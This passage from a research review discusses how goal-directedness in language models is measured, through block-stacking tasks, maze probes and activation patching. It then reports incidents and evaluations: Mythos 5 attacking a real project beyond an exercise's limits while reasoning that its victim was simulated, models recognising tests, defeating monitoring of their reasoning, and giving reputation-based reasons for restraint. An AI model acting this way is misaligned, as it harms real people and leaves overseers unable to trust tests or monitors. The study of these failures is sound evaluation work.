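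Every model took significantly fewer measurements of each block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 centimetres. At least three of these were too high, because no block was taller than 10 centimetres. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it went ahead without doing so and built a worse arrangement than it could have. In a run of the simplest task, however, the same model measured the two most promising blocks four times each and stacked the right pair.

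A model's GD did not always match its success. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building an arrangement that someone else had specified, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement, so its GD was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes in Plan and Execute but still had a very high GD, because they did about as well as expected from their separate abilities.

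The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. That order also mostly matched the results of a persistence test, in which a tower collapsed partway through and the model could either rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it, but even the encouraged model did not perform as well as its abilities allowed.

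Everitt and colleagues tested whether models simply get worse as a conversation gets longer. They led the Gemini models through the task's separate steps in one long conversation. The models generally did better than when they tackled the whole task on their own, so length can't fully explain their weaker performance there.

Putting the steps together may also be an ability in its own right, which is harder to rule out. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right idea, although in three tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. But someone who knows they should check their work and doesn't may be careless or easily distracted. The measure counts both as a lack of goal-directedness, unless the experimenter tests for distraction separately.

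A model with a low GD may also be strongly pursuing another goal. Developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, and a model that measures each block only once may be doing what that training rewarded. Everitt and colleagues compare this with people and animals, which always weigh a task against other goals such as saving energy.

### A maze in plain view

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose inner workings outsiders can examine because its weights are public. They first used mazes with the unexplored squares hidden. The model ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1 Thinking, then a frontier model, also retraced its steps for no reason. It was hard to tell whether the models failed because they lacked the ability or lacked the goal, so in the main experiments the researchers showed GPT-OSS-20B the whole grid.

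The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open spaces to full mazes. At each turn the model read the grid as text and moved one square up, down, left or right. It was instructed to take the shortest route to a goal square. In open grids all its moves were on a shortest route, but in full mazes only 66.6% were.

The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them or swapped the start and the goal, none of which makes a grid harder. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no significant difference in the model's performance. This result counts against simple rival descriptions such as "it tends to go right", which had predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour well. An agent with that tendency should do worse when the goal moves to the other side.

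Adding a key had more effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key. The model collected the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

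Amin and Singh's reasoning about an agent that passes through a second square on its way to the first would suggest that the model places a small value on keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. The instructions may have contributed, because they explained at some length how keys open doors. Whatever the cause, assuming that the model wants to reach the goal square predicts most of what it does, and assuming that it is also drawn to keys predicts a little more.

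### Is the model following its own map?

A mistaken move could still be sensible if the model has misread the grid. Suppose the goal is three squares straight up with nothing in the way, but the model represents it as one square further to the right. Moving right would then be a mistake, but it would bring the model closer to where it represents the goal as being.

To recover that map, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations from just before it began to reason. The probe predicted whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, and was correct about 70% of the time. The recovered map represented walls poorly, but the probe's top predictions for the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids.

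They then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with what the model did:

| Grid size | Moves correct in the real grid | Moves correct on the decoded map | Mistaken moves that were correct on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
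| Average | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were optimal on the map decoded from the model. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from the model's imprecise map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Some of these matches must be luck. If the real grid has one best move and the map has a different one, a mistake chosen at random will match the map one time in three. The average match rate is well above that, but in full mazes it was only 37.4%, so luck could explain many of the matches there. The real grid also predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does, which suggests that the probe misses some of what the model has taken in and that some errors on the map come from the probe.

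The probe's flexibility is another reason for doubt. On 11-by-11 grids it got 75.7% of squares right, while a simpler, linear probe got only 39.1%. The more processing a probe needs to extract information, the less sure we can be that the model itself uses the information in that form.

Even a perfect map read from a model's activations would not show that the model uses the map to choose its moves. Likewise, we can read the air pressure from a barometer, but pushing the needle doesn't change the weather. Researchers test for a causal role with activation patching, in which they copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes.

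Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in where the agent or the goal was, so that no move was best in both. They kept only pairs where the model moved correctly on both grids, then copied activations from its run on one grid into its run on the other. If the copied activations contained the map the model was using, its move should have changed to suit the grid they came from. The move changed in 0 of 456 runs when they copied activations at a single layer, but it always changed when they copied all the layers at once.

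The success with all layers is only weak evidence that the model uses the map. Replacing everything that the model has computed about the grid doesn't isolate the map, because it is close to showing the model a different grid. Replacing everything just before the answer has the same problem, since it is close to giving the model a different answer. The failures don't prove that the map is unused either, because the model may hold the same information in many layers, and the unchanged layers may outweigh the one that the researchers changed.

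Xu and Rivera had earlier tried to detect goal-directedness from a language model's activations. In small artificial environments, they had distinguished sparse rewards, attached to only a few states or steps, from dense rewards, attached to many. Sparse rewards should favour policies that look far ahead. To imitate this difference in a language model, they trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies received a training signal from every token (a word or part of a word) in the text, and others from only one or ten tokens chosen at random.

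A classifier then learned to tell the copies apart by their activations. When Xu and Rivera tried it on models trained on a different set of maths problems, it correctly ranked the copies from the one-word ones, as the most sparsely trained, to the every-word ones, as the least. So the classifier detects something about training that carries over to new material. But a model that learns from one word in a passage doesn't have to plan for a distant reward, and Xu and Rivera described these results as preliminary. They had also found no agreed standard of goal-directedness to check the classifier against.

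### What models say about their conduct

Asking a model what it is doing is much easier than decoding its activations, but its answers may not match its behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a hacking exercise, and the incident led to an unusually direct test of whether they match. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model overstepped the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

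Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. An agent on a long task regularly writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model carry on with a simulated internet or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

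With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16, it attacked in every run in which it continued the task.

The test resembles outcome devaluation, since the researchers changed what the model knew about the result of its act and watched whether the act stopped. It also resembles the block experiments. Models in those experiments measured carefully when measuring was the only task, and Mythos 5 recognised the harm when that was the only question, but the models did not make full use of these abilities while working on something larger. An inability to understand the evidence therefore does not explain Mythos 5's attack.

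The attacks did respond to instructions. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. This explicit ban had much more effect than the information that the victim was real. Perhaps rules influence the model's behaviour much more than harm does, or perhaps its reasoning rarely covers harm while it is working on a task. The second explanation has some support, because across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

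Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked even though, when asked after the same kind of summary, they said an attack would do harm. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models. A model's stated view can therefore depend on how the question is worded, as people's survey answers do.

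Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it found a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was not real, and saw none that the maintainer was real.

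One-sided errors suggest what the report calls motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue. A more innocent explanation is that most people in hacking exercises are invented, and a model that expected this would make the same kind of errors. Either way, a monitor that trusts the model's written reasoning could be misled. Anthropic had earlier analysed a separate incident of its own involving Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues note that the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in that incident, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions seem justified.

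### When a model recognises a test

Opus 5.5 was the only model in the comparison that never attacked. Its written reasoning also showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain its better conduct. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a test.

Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals, as the bounds worked out by Bellot and colleagues showed, and "this is a test" is a belief that can change everything. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. Either a model would never attack, or it attacks whenever it fails to recognise a test. If it recognises a share r of tests, each independently, the probability that it is the dangerous kind after n tests without an attack is

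rⁿ / (1 + rⁿ)

| Share of tests it would recognise | After one clean test | After ten clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 47% | 26% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose we want to know whether a model always behaves well or does so only when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises half of the tests, good behaviour in ten of them is strong evidence that it always behaves well. If it recognises all of them, even good behaviour in a thousand tests would not help us distinguish between the two possibilities.

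The same caution applies to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, in which Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do some of the work. An open refusal is easier to interpret than an absence of sabotage, because it shows what the model will not do and is hard to mistake for a lack of ability.

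Researchers usually judge from a model's written reasoning whether it has recognised a test, but a model could recognise one without writing this down. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reviewed Google's safety report on that model and found that the model recognised tests much more often, with mixed evidence on how far this affected the results. The model's reasoning was readable by default, but it could often defeat monitoring of that reasoning when it had an incentive to, though doing so somewhat reduced its performance on hard tasks.

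thezvi also quotes a passage in which Argon wrote that if it hijacked a compiler (a program that turns code into a form a computer can run), it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper, so it must not do so. Avoiding the hijack is the right choice, but the reason it wrote down was about being found out. An AI that cared only about its reputation would make the same choice whenever it thought researchers were watching. To find out whether that reason matters, an experimenter would have to make the model believe that nobody would ever know.

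That becomes harder as models get better at spotting simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

When a model recognises a test, its bad behaviour can also look harmless. If it correctly writes that its victims are simulated and then attacks them, a developer may conclude that it would spare real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still count such attacks as important evidence of a problem. Some models also write during ordinary use that they are in a simulation, and in the July incident Mythos 5 described real people as simulated.
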